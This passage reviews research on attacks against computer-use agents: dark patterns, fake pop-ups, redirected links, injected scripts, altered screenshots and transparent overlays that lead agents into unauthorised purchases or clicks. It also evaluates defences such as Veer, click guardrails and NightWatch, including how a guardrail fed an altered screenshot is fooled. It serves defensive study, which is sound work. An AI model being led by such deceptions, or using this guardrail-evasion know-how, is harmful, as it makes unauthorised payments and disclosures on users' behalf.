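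| Total 20% too high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Pop-ups almost never fooled GPT-5.1, but it paid the inflated total every time. The detailed rules helped it notice unrequested items, but its task completion rate in those cases fell from 53% to 9%.

Better grounding did not make the purchases safer. Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with plain screenshots and with numbered labels on the elements. In the tasks with an inflated total, the labels raised completion from 23% to 63%, but the agent never noticed the wrong total in either setup, so it completed more overpriced purchases with the labels.

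Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found a similar result in *DECEPTICON*, using 700 tasks. For 600 of them, they also built a version of the page without the dark pattern. On those pages, agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome. With the dark pattern present, agents produced that outcome in 60 to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. The rate was 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, which clicked at coordinates, and 70.8% for GPT-5, which chose numbered elements. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more susceptible, although GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o in their main comparison.

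More recently, *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on WebDecept and on TrickyArena, a set of websites built for *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025). On TrickyArena, the dark pattern succeeded in 29.5% of runs with one dark pattern, and at least one succeeded in 54.4% of runs with several. On WebDecept, deceptions succeeded in 37.5% of runs overall. The published percentages imply that they succeeded in about 78 of the 90 runs with redirected links or inflated totals, compared with about 40 of the other 225. These two deceptions look the most like a normal purchase, and they remain the hardest to resist.

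These tests use purpose-built or copied websites. *SusBench* (2025) instead inserts nine types of dark pattern into live websites, which makes the test more realistic but harder to repeat exactly.

### Was the pop-up there when the agent looked?

An agent can judge whether to click a pop-up that is in its screenshot, but it may click one that appears later without having seen it, such as the Forbes advertisement that slid over a link while the agent was thinking. The two cases need different defences even when the harm is the same. For example, rereading a price just before clicking reveals any increase since the screenshot. But if the checkout page already showed an inflated total, rereading it gives the same number, and the agent has to add up the cart to find the error.

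Zhang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Cuvin and colleagues all put the deception in what the agent sees, so their results concern judgement. Other tests combine several causes. RealGUINoise counts unsafe actions under deceptive banners and delays together, so a developer can't use its overall figure to decide whether to add a hit test or train the model to distrust banners. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports a 73.0% attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combines threats in the environment with harms the agent starts itself. The cause can also be ambiguous with ordinary distractions, such as the desktop subtitles from music programs in *AgentHijack* (2026), which could cover a button before or after the screenshot.

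A study could separate the causes by showing the same pop-up just before the screenshot in half the runs and just after it in the other half. It should also record which target the agent named. The problem was timing or aim if the agent named "Confirm" and hit the pop-up, but judgement if it named the pop-up's button.

Fixing the timing problem can expose the agent to deception. If a pop-up appears while the agent is thinking, a pre-action check may cancel the planned click. The agent then takes a new screenshot that includes the pop-up, and may decide to click it. The check has worked as designed, but the agent is no safer unless it can also recognise the deception.

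### Knowing which program or website a control belongs to

The browser and the operating system can often identify where a control came from, even when the picture doesn't show it. Shi and colleagues tested a pop-up announcing a critical update, and GPT-4o clicked it in 62% of runs with the brief warning. Software could have established that the box came from a web page, not the operating system.

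The browser also has access to each link's destination. The redirected links in WebDecept looked normal in the screenshot, but the accessibility tree contained the real destination. Four of the five models followed the links every time, even with a rule against leaving the site, and GPT-4o did so in 84% of runs. A program could compare each link's address with the current site, without using a model, and block links that lead elsewhere. This would also block some harmless clicks, because shops often send customers to a separate payment site. None of these studies measured how well such a check would work.

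The owner of a window or page may not have written all of its content. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could buy an advertising slot or inject a script into a website. An advertisement in a frame from another site has its own address, but a pop-up created by an injected script appears to belong to the site itself.

Phone agents have the same problem. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) considers the risk to phone agents from false product listings and social media posts inside trustworthy apps. *MobileProbe* (2026) separates this kind of content from fake dialogs that a modified app draws in its own window. Identifying the app could expose a fake dialog, but not a false listing in a genuine shopping app or a warranty that the shop added to the cart.

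### Comparing the action with the user's request

An agent can recognise a dark pattern and still fail to act on it. Tang, Chen and colleagues found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a ticked box for sharing personal information but left it ticked because unticking it wasn't part of the task.

A control can instead ask whether the user authorised everything the action would do. Let $C(a, s)$ be the set of consequences of action $a$ in state $s$, and $A_u$ the set of outcomes that request $u$ authorises. The action may go ahead only if

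$$C(a, s) \subseteq A_u.$$

If the user asked for a water bottle and the shop has added a warranty to the order, "Checkout" is the right button, but clicking it would also buy something the user did not authorise. Yang and colleagues built a defence called Veer to prevent this. Veer extracts the authorised outcomes from the user's request and must quote the user's words for each one, so nothing on the page can extend the list. Before each action, a model predicts the consequences. If any of them is unauthorised, Veer plans a correction, such as removing the warranty, carries it out and checks the result before the agent continues with the task.

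They compared Veer with other defences, including VIGIL, which checks actions against the user's intent, and an adapted version of DUDE, which gives the agent guidance about deceptive elements. All of them used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Defence | TrickyArena, one dark pattern: deceived | TrickyArena, one dark pattern: task completed | WebDecept: deceived | WebDecept: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
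| None | 29.5% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 47.6% |
| DUDE, adapted | 34.1% | 86.4% | 35.9% | 55.6% |
| VIGIL | 15.9% | 71.6% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Veer | 4.5% | 86.4% | 0.3% | 41.0% |

*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua et al., 2026) reported that DUDE reduced susceptibility by 53.8% on the paper's own benchmark, but the gain did not carry over to these websites. VIGIL prevented most deceptions on WebDecept, but the agent finished only a tenth of its tasks.

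Veer's lower completion rate on WebDecept is less worrying. In 90 of the 315 runs, the benchmark specified no safe way to finish, and the percentages imply that Veer completed none of those. In the other 225, the agent completed 57.3% with Veer and 50.2% without a defence. When Yang and colleagues made Veer block unauthorised actions instead of correcting the page that caused them, completion on TrickyArena fell from 86.4% to 51.1%.

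Veer uses the same model as the agent, so it may share the agent's misreadings. A separate intent classifier could reduce these shared errors. With the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, the agent safely completed 44.1% of the TrickyArena tasks that had several dark patterns, compared with 67.6% with Luna. Calling a model before every action also lengthens the time between observation and action, so the software still needs to check the live page just before the click.

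### Asking the user before a consequential step

A person can catch a mistake the agent missed if the agent stops to ask. OpenAI's earlier agent, o3 Operator, asked for confirmation before finalising transactions. For its newer models, OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when it must get approval. The tests used workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items.

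| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. It didn't reduce Astra's disclosures of private data. OpenAI chose these tasks to be difficult, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. They also measure harmful outcomes, so they don't show how often the policy would interrupt a harmless task with needless questions.

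Tang and colleagues studied what people do when they supervise an agent. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause the recording or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with the agent. Across 16 types of dark pattern, average avoidance rose from about 72% when participants worked alone to 85% when they supervised the agent. For boxes ticked in advance, it rose from 33% to 80%, but for pages that wrongly implied that users had to register, it fell from 40% to 25%. The results for single patterns are rough because each figure comes from only about 11 people.

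Some of the improvement came from participants abandoning tasks when the agent did something unexpected. Supervision also narrowed their attention mainly to what the agent selected, and 66% of responses reported no dark pattern, compared with 59% when participants worked alone. Several found it tiring to follow the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions at the same time.

Asking the user to approve only payments and other consequential steps would demand less attention, and Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined the agent's actions when it asked for approval. But if the agent overlooked a warranty in the cart and asks "Buy the water bottle?", the user will probably say yes and buy the warranty too. The software could instead copy every item and the total from the live checkout page into the question, so that the user sees the warranty before paying for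 it.

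## Checking each click separately, before and after it happens

Users can't approve every click, so software has to check most of them. A separate program can examine each click before it happens and prevent a wrong one, if the program doesn't repeat the agent's mistake. The agent can also compare the screen before and after a click, but this can only detect a wrong click after it has happened.

### From Hardy's compiler to a click on the wrong button

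Liu and colleagues take the term "confused deputy" from Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler with permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. When a user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user had no right to change.

A computer-use agent also has permissions that it can apply to the wrong object. Let $s'$ be the screenshot the model receives and $a = f(s')$ the click it chooses. A visual confused deputy event occurs when the element the model means to click differs from the element at that position on the real screen:

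$$e_{\text{perceived}} \neq e_{\text{actual}}.$$

Unlike the binding condition, this covers misreadings and altered screenshots as well as changes before the click. It doesn't cover deception.

### Comparing each click with stored examples

Liu and colleagues built a guardrail that receives the screenshot, the click position and the agent's written reasoning before each click. It checks them in two channels:

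1. **Picture:** It cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click position and compares it with stored pictures of restricted and permitted buttons.
2. **Text:** It compares the agent's reasoning with stored descriptions of dangerous actions, such as "permanently delete all files from the system", and safe ones, such as "save the current document to disk".

A small model turns each picture or sentence into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar lists. The guardrail measures the similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

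$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

If $R$ is the set of restricted examples and $P$ the set of permitted ones, a channel flags the click with embedding $v$ when its closest match is a restricted example:

$$\max_{r \in R} \cos(v, r) > \max_{p \in P} \cos(v, p).$$

In the basic design, the guardrail blocks the click if either channel flags it. Suppose the agent misreads a red "Delete" button in the calendar as "Confirm". Its reasoning sounds harmless, but the picture resembles a stored "Delete All" button, so the guardrail blocks the click.

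The picture channel would also block that click if the user had asked to delete the booking, because it doesn't compare the button with the agent's goal. In a test with 13 desktop scenarios, the guardrail blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. It wrongly blocked a click on an ordinary "Send" button and a deletion the user had requested. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail detected a real mismatch in only one of the seven harmful clicks, when the agent clicked "Install Now" but meant "Cancel". It blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous.

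### What 1,040 simulated clicks measured

The largest test simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each of 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro. The guardrail stopped about 682 of the 780 wrong clicks (87.4% recall). It allowed about 231 of the 260 correct ones (88.8% specificity) and blocked the other 29.

These figures come from a variant in which the picture channel decides and the text channel can only block additional clicks. The plain rule would have done worse. In one setup, the text channel alone flagged every click. Even with stored sentences grouped by application, it misjudged 24.2% of the correct clicks.

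The wrong clicks may also have been easy to recognise. In their error analysis, Liu and colleagues contrast pictures of interface elements with "random crops", which suggests the simulated errors landed at random places on the screen. A patch of empty canvas looks quite different from a button. An agent that misreads the screen is more likely to click the wrong button, and the guardrail did worst in programs with many small, similar toolbar icons.

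### Grey buttons and unfamiliar instructions

Many buttons look the same whether the action behind them is safe or dangerous. Liu and colleagues tested 20 cases with grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", ten of them dangerous. The text channel caught all ten dangerous cases without blocking a safe one, while the picture channel caught none.

But the text channel had unusually clear evidence. In one dangerous case, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was sending stolen access keys to an outside server. An agent that has misread the screen instead describes the action it believes it is taking. If it mistakes a grey "Delete" for "Confirm", it will write that it is approving the booking. The text will then pass the check, and the picture may pass too.

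The text channel also depends heavily on its stored examples. Liu and colleagues tested it on instructions from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks, comparing each instruction with all the others. It caught 96% of the harmful instructions and allowed 98% of the harmless ones. When they replaced the stored examples with ones from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use software tools, the channel blocked every harmless instruction.

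More examples don't always help. In the 13 desktop scenarios, doubling the number of stored sentences reduced the number of safe clicks allowed from four of six to three. A company would therefore have to choose examples for its own programs and retest the collection whenever it changed.

The check itself is fast, at about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre processor, so it adds little to the observation-to-action gap.

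### How often are an agent's clicks wrong?

An alarm's value depends on how common wrong clicks are. Liu and colleagues state that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of agents that can use both clicks and software tools.

Jia and colleagues report how many tasks agents complete, how well they choose when to use tools, and how many steps they take, but not how often their clicks miss. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks when it had tools and up to 50 steps, so it failed 56.7%. Liu and colleagues appear to have mistaken the share of failed tasks for the share of missed clicks.

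The difference is large, because one bad step can spoil a long task. Claude 4 Sonnet took about 20 steps per task. If every task had exactly 20 steps and any bad step caused failure, independently each time, a success rate of 43.3% would mean that

$$1 - 0.433^{1/20} \approx 4\%$$

of steps went wrong. This is only a rough guide, since agents can recover from some errors and can fail without misclicking. It is still far more plausible than 56.7%.

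### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 clicks are wrong. At the measured rates, the guardrail blocks about 44 of them. It also blocks 11.2% of the 950 correct clicks, or about 106, so only about 29% of the 150 clicks it blocks are wrong.

In general, if a share $p$ of clicks is wrong, the recall is $r$ and the specificity is $q$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-q)(1-p)}.$$

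In the ScreenSpot-Pro test, three quarters of the clicks were wrong, so 96% of the alarms were correct. The table shows how the share of correct alarms falls as the agent improves.

| Wrong clicks per 1,000 | Wrong clicks stopped | Correct clicks blocked | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750, as in the test | 656 | 28 | 96% |
| 200 | 175 | 90 | 66% |
| 50 | 44 | 106 | 29% |
| 10 | 9 | 111 | 7% |
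| 1 | About 1 | 112 | 0.8% |

A user who had to review every alarm would soon approve them without looking. Even an agent that never misclicked would face at least one false abort in about 91% of twenty-click tasks. For at least half the alarms to be right when 5% of clicks are wrong, the guardrail could block at most 4.6% of correct clicks.

A false alarm is less disruptive if it triggers a second look instead of a question to the user. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, proposes sending risky clicks to the strongest available model. That model might recognise that the user did ask for a deletion, but waiting for its answer would lengthen the observation-to-action gap.

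A company could also use the guardrail only for a few buttons that can cause serious harm, such as one that resets passwords. The guardrail would then interrupt far fewer ordinary clicks.

### Where the guardrail gets its picture

Liu and colleagues describe the guardrail as working outside the agent's perception. It uses a separate model, so it may not repeat the agent's misreadings. But it also needs a screenshot of the real screen, and their main paper doesn't specify where that screenshot comes from.

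The companion paper describes running the guardrail in a *proxy*, a program that passes messages between the agent's software and its models. There the guardrail would receive whatever screenshot the agent's software forwards. If someone has altered that screenshot to show "Confirm" where the real screen has "Delete", the guardrail will cut its square from the altered screenshot. The agent's reasoning will match that screenshot too, so both channels will allow the click.

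In Liu and colleagues' demonstration with an altered screenshot, the guardrail correctly blocked the dangerous button. The square must have shown the real button, so the result doesn't apply to a guardrail that receives only the altered screenshot. The researchers themselves claim only partial protection against altered screenshots.

The guardrail could instead take its own screenshot directly from the operating system just before the click. The table shows what the picture channel could then detect, provided the real "Delete" button looks dangerous. The entries follow from the design and have not been tested separately.

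| What goes wrong | Square from the forwarded screenshot | Square from the guardrail's own new screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads "Delete" as "Confirm" | Can stop the click | Can stop the click |
| "Delete" moves under the click after the screenshot | Misses it | Can stop the click |
| An altered screenshot shows "Confirm" in place of "Delete" | Misses it | Can stop the click |
| A transparent layer receives the click | Misses it | Misses it |

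The text channel can't be independent in this way, because its evidence comes from the agent. A compromised agent could also supply false reasoning.

### A separate check can have its own faults

The small model behind the guardrail is part of the vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that directs requests to different AI models. In a later test described in vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026), the deployed version ranked the wrong category highest for 9 of 11 images. It rated medical X-rays as closer to semiconductors than to medicine.

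The faults were in the deployed code, which processed the model's output incorrectly and prepared the images differently than the original version did. The developers had first suspected that the model was too weak, but the original version of the same model scored 10 out of 10. After the repairs, the deployed and original versions produced nearly identical embeddings for all 20 images in a further test.

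vLLM doesn't link these faults to the guardrail study, so its results may have come from the correct version. The case still shows that a check can have the same kind of code faults as the agent's harness. A developer should therefore run known safe and dangerous buttons through the installed guardrail.

### Predicting what a click will do

After a click, the agent can compare the result with its prediction. In *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a phone agent called VeriGUI predicts the effect of each action, such as "the settings page will open". At the next step, it compares the new screen with that prediction and reports either success or no change. If it reports no change, it looks for the cause and tries something else.

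Zhang and colleagues trained VeriGUI partly on artificial failures. They showed it an unchanged screen with a history that listed the last action as having taken place. In a second training stage, the model earned one point for correctly judging whether the last action had worked. It lost half a point for reporting a failure when the action had worked, and two points for reporting a success when it had failed.

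These penalties favour caution. If the model thinks the action worked with probability $q$, reporting success earns $q - 2(1-q)$ points on average, and reporting no change earns $(1-q) - 0.5q$. Reporting success is better only if $q > 2/3$.

On a test with unchanged screens, the seven-billion-parameter version chose a correct recovery action in 52.5% of cases, compared with 34.1% for its base model. The three-billion-parameter version improved from 35.0% to 51.1%. Training the smaller model only on successful actions lowered its score to 29.7%, so the examples of failure were important.

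The larger version also completed more tasks in AndroidWorld, a test with live phone apps (25.1% compared with 14.9%). But it took 2.4 seconds per step instead of 1.3, because it wrote more.

VeriGUI's main weakness is the assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. If the agent deletes a booking instead of approving it, the screen changes, but VeriGUI has no separate verdict for an unexpected change. It might report no change and click again, possibly on the next booking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness test doesn't cover unintended effects, but they take the AndroidWorld result as a sign that the checking carries over to other failures.

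### Describing the change before judging it

Desktop agents often have a *reflector*, a step in which a model compares the screens before and after an action. The model can easily miss a small change on a large screen. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026), wrong judgements by an ordinary reflector caused 61 of 223 failed runs with one model. The reflector misidentified the changes in 43 of those runs, and in the other 18 it identified them correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

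Ma and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks. Their method, Evidence-First Reflection, works in three steps:

1. Ordinary software compares the pixels, draws numbered boxes around the changed areas and marks where the agent clicked.
2. A model describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as an advancing clock. It knows the type and position of the action, but not its purpose.
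3. The model then learns the purpose and judges from the remaining changes whether the action succeeded.

Withholding the purpose keeps the model from describing what it expects to see. In the calendar, the model would report that a booking had disappeared before learning that the agent had meant to approve it. When Ma and colleagues revealed the purpose in the second step, task success fell by 1.4 percentage points.

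The first step resembles PUSV's comparison of two screenshots, but here a changed pixel doesn't cancel anything. A model can therefore sort harmless changes from important ones, which PUSV doesn't have time to do before a click.

In tests with one of the models, the method raised the reflector's accuracy by 7.1 points. Across four models, average task success rose by 5.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and by 5.0 on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Tasks took 15.8% longer on the first benchmark and 13.3% longer on the second. The strongest of the four models gained as much as the weaker ones, but it completed only 59.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Agents that now complete about 90% have fewer failures left for a reflector to correct.

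### Checking the state of a control

Some effects are easier to check without a screenshot. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool for desktop agents that uses the accessibility information in Mac programs. It organises each action into four stages:

1. **Observe:** It lists the controls on the screen with their names, states and positions, and adds text recognised in the screenshot.
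2. **Ground:** The agent chooses a control from the list.
3. **Act:** The tool presses the control through the operating system if it can, and clicks at coordinates otherwise.
4. **Verify:** It reads the screen again and checks, for example, whether a box is now ticked or a dialog has closed. If the evidence is weak, it records that instead of assuming success.

With TACTILE, the success rate of OpenAI's agent Codex rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where programs provided useful accessibility information, and from 27.8% to 33.3% on the others. These gains come from the whole tool, including its better lists of targets, so they don't show how much verification contributed.

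Three other agents also improved, but their scores are upper limits. For each task, Liu, Zhong and Shi took the best result of three runs, one without TACTILE and two with it, so the combined score can't fall below the score without TACTILE.

The table compares the gains in completed tasks. The tests and models differ, so it doesn't rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
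|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGUI, seven billion parameters | AndroidWorld | 14.9% | 25.1% |
| Evidence-First Reflection, average of four models | OSWorld-Verified | 42.1% | 48.0% |
| Evidence-First Reflection, average of four models | WindowsAgentArena | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| TACTILE with Codex | Mac desktop tasks | 41.1% | 50.0% |

### When it is too late to recover

All of these gains are in task completion, and none of the studies measured how much harm the checks prevented. A check after the click is enough if the agent opens the wrong menu, because the agent can close it and try again. The agent may also be able to restore a booking it deleted. But a check after the click can't recall a payment or a private message.

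A check made after the click may not detect an attack. If a transparent layer sends an order form to an attacker, the page can still display an ordinary confirmation.

TACTILE's instructions reduce this risk by dividing high-risk actions into locating, drafting, verifying and submitting. For a bank transfer, the agent would find the form, fill it in, read back the recipient and the amount, and only then click "Send". This would let it correct a wrong account number before any money moved.

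The agent still needs to check the last click separately beforehand, since "Send" could move or the amount could change after the agent reads it. Liu, Zhong and Shi also note that some programs give no reliable sign of whether an action worked, and suggest that high-risk actions may need the user's confirmation.

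## Watching the screen continuously instead of taking single screenshots

The checks described so far take one extra screenshot shortly before or after a click. NightWatch, which Su and colleagues published in November 2026, adds a small model that monitors the screen continuously at ten frames a second. If the screen changes at the wrong moment, NightWatch can interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel its next action. It doesn't change the agent's own model or instructions.

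The small model, called the watcher, has 0.8 billion parameters and never chooses what to click. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared, and gives each answer a probability. Ordinary code compares these probabilities with fixed thresholds to determine whether to intervene.

### Acting too late and looking too early

Su and colleagues define two timing failures. For the first, let $v(a, s)$ be 1 if action $a$ is valid on screen $s$ and 0 if it isn't. If the agent chose the action from screenshot $o$, and the screen is $s'$ when the action takes effect, the action is stale when

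$$v(a, o) > v(a, s').$$

The action was valid on the screenshot but is no longer valid on the live screen. Misreading the screenshot doesn't count, because the resulting action was never valid.

The second failure is premature observation, where the agent takes its next screenshot before the screen has finished responding to the last action. A longer pause helps but wastes time, as it does in software tests. In the desktop runs without NightWatch, half the screens settled within 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 1% took 15.8 seconds or more, so no fixed pause length suits all of them.

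These runs also show how often the screen changes during ordinary work. Su and colleagues had an agent attempt 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks three times each. They could not tell from the recordings whether an action was still valid, so they counted a step as stale if anything significant on the screen changed between the screenshot and the action. By that measure, 17.4% of steps were stale. But for actions aimed at a target, such as clicks, the area around the target changed only 1.2% of the time. So roughly one changed screen in 14 affected the target, not far from the one in 20 assumed in the earlier calculation for web pages.

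If 1.2% of clicks land on a target that has changed, about a fifth of twenty-click tasks would include at least one such click. Some of those changes would be harmless, such as a button changing colour.

### Interrupt, cancel or end the wait

NightWatch can step in at three points:

1. **While the agent is reasoning:** The watcher examines each significant change for a new dialog, an error message or a different page. If the probability of any of these reaches 50%, the software stops the reasoning and restarts the step from a new screenshot.
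2. **Just before the action:** The watcher judges whether the target has gone, changed or disappeared under something else, and whether a new dialog has opened. If any of these reaches 80%, the software discards the action and the agent decides again.
3. **After the action:** The software takes the next screenshot once nothing has changed for 0.3 seconds, the watcher is at least 99% sure that the screen has settled, and it puts the chance that something is still loading below 50%. If the watcher doesn't confirm this, the software falls back on a longer quiet period, and it never waits more than 10 seconds.

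The third rule needs a model because a page that pauses halfway through loading looks as still as a finished one, which is also a problem for test tools. To train the watcher to tell the two apart, Su and colleagues recorded an agent at work, picked moments when the screen was still, and labelled a moment "settled" only if nothing changed during the following second. In a validation test, the watcher correctly identified 183 of 196 finished screens and ended the wait too early at one of 201 other moments. A page that pauses for longer than a second would still get the wrong label in training.

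On the desktop tasks, an agent that waited for the pixels to stop changing spent 180 seconds per task on everything other than reasoning, compared with 113 seconds with NightWatch.

### A click on a swatch that has moved

In one of the test games, the agent had to click the swatch that matched a target colour while the swatches rotated. It saw the cyan swatch at (640, 378) and decided to click it. The agent took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then an orange swatch was in the same place.

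Before sending the click, the software gave the watcher close-ups of the click position from the old screenshot and the live screen. The watcher estimated a 97% probability that the cyan swatch was gone, so the software discarded the click. The agent looked again, and its next click solved the task.

The second click could also have been too late, because restarting doesn't make the agent faster. NightWatch allows at most two interruptions and two cancellations per step, so that a busy page can't hold up the agent forever. A third outdated click would therefore go ahead. That may be reasonable in a game, but before a payment it would be safer to stop and ask the user.

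### Results on desktops and changing web pages

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch on the same 100 desktop tasks and on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, a collection of changing web pages that Li and Shi (2026) introduced in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*. They measured it against PUSV, which compares two screenshots just before each click, and AOI, Li and Shi's method of adding pictures captured between steps to the agent's next observation. Each agent attempted every task three times. The table gives the results for the larger agent, which ran on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash model. The figures after "±" are standard deviations across the three runs.

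| Method | Stale steps, desktop | Premature observations, desktop | Tasks completed, desktop | Tasks completed, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 17.4% | 9.6% | 66.3% ± 4.5 | 39.5% ± 4.2 |
| AOI | 8.9% | 3.5% | 63.0% ± 3.6 | 37.4% ± 4.2 |
| PUSV | 12.2% | 7.1% | 67.3% ± 0.6 | 33.3% ± 4.2 |
| NightWatch | 8.3% | 2.6% | 68.0% ± 3.6 | 44.2% ± 5.1 |

NightWatch halved the share of stale steps on the desktop, mostly by taking screenshots at better moments. The published times imply about 29 steps per task, so NightWatch avoided roughly 2.5 stale steps per task. It interrupted the agent only 0.48 times per task and cancelled 0.03 actions, which together could account for about a fifth of the improvement. AOI did almost as well without cancelling any actions, partly because its agent waits longer after each one.

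The gain in success on the web pages is uncertain. The rise from 39.5% to 44.2% is only seven more successes in 147 attempts, and the spreads overlap. The baseline also varied. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the usual two-second pause in their own software and ran it separately, the agent completed 33.3% of the tasks. A smaller agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, completed 34.7% both with and without NightWatch.

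There is better evidence that cancellation stops outdated clicks. When Su and colleagues switched it off on the web pages, the share of aimed actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%, so cancellation appears to prevent about three quarters of these actions. Even with cancellation on, at a rate of 3.6%, about half of twenty-click tasks on such pages would include at least one outdated click.

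A larger watcher did worse because it was so slow that its view of the screen was out of date by the time it responded. Su and colleagues tried a model with 27 billion parameters, which took 7.6 seconds per call, and the agent completed 32.7% of the web tasks.

### What the PUSV test shows about false aborts

Xu ran only a few harmless trials of PUSV, all on a quiet desktop. Su and colleagues tested it on ordinary tasks with no attacker, and it cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps, or about one per task. In runs without PUSV, the target's surroundings changed in only about 1.2% of aimed actions, so at least two thirds of these cancellations were probably false aborts.

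On the desktop, the false aborts slowed the agent, but it completed about as many tasks as before because it took a new screenshot and decided again after each one. The agent discarded 15 seconds of reasoning per task, compared with 2.5 seconds with NightWatch. PUSV also took 1.4 seconds per click in this setup, although Xu had measured less than 0.1 seconds.

On the web pages, the agent completed 58 of 147 attempts without PUSV and 49 with it. The whole drop came from live dashboards, where successes fell from 19 to 14 of 27 attempts, and short notifications, where they fell from 11 to 6 of 30. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to harmless refreshes that set off the pixel comparison. As with NightWatch's gain, the spreads overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

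A false abort therefore does more harm when the agent has little time to act. An agent can approve a calendar booking ten seconds later without a problem, but if a server alarm must be answered within seconds, cancelling the correct click may mean nobody answers it.

NightWatch averaged only 0.03 cancellations per desktop task, so it can have made few false aborts of this kind. But 0.8% of aimed actions still went ahead on a changed target, and Su and colleagues don't report how many of those changes mattered. Across both benchmarks, only one of the 149 tasks succeeded in every run without NightWatch and failed in every run with it.

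### Updating a click instead of starting over

PUSV and NightWatch both make the agent decide again after a cancelled click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, show that this can turn a success into a failure. They divide each step into four events: the screen changes, the agent's software receives a picture of the change, the software commits to an action, and the application receives the action. A step can then fail in four ways:

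- **Missed:** The information disappears before the software receives a picture of it.
- **Stale:** The software has a newer picture but commits to an action based on an older one.
- **Invalidated:** The action is right at commitment but wrong when it arrives.
- **Late:** The action arrives after the deadline.

"Stale" has a narrower meaning here than in Su and colleagues' definition, which also covers invalidated actions. This matters because a newer picture can correct a stale action only before the software sends it.

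Even a quick answer can take effect late. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents in games that keep running while they think, therefore measures two delays. Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's answer. Action age, which is the same as the observation-to-action gap, is the time from the observation until the game applies the action.

Chen and Wang's system, Chronotope, keeps receiving pictures of the screen while the model works on an action. The model proposes an operation, such as "click", with details such as the position. Before committing, Chronotope compares the proposal with the newest picture. It keeps the action if nothing relevant has changed, updates the details if only they are out of date, or has the model decide again if the operation itself is wrong. In the calendar example, it would keep "click Confirm" and replace the old coordinates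 with the button's new position.

The following results are for a 27-billion-parameter model, with 100 trials in each case.

| Change while the model is thinking | Keep the action | Start again | Update the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
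| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushes a button down | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

For the slow balloon, the original click would have hit, but restarting took so long that every trial failed. Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. Updating worked in every row because it needed no second call to the model and took about a millisecond.

However, Chen and Wang wrote the updates separately for each kind of task. The near-perfect scores therefore show that suitable updates work, but not that software could find one on an unfamiliar page. With another model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating raised success on a faster balloon from 0 to 69 out of 100.

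An update also changes an action without the model's approval, so the software must distinguish details it may change from those that need a new decision. If a login code changes from 5858 to 2860, the user wants the new code typed. But if a ticket rises from $500 to $700 and the user's limit is $600, the change should make the model decide again, as Chronotope does when a trading signal changes from "buy" to "sell".

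### Extra pictures and prepared answers

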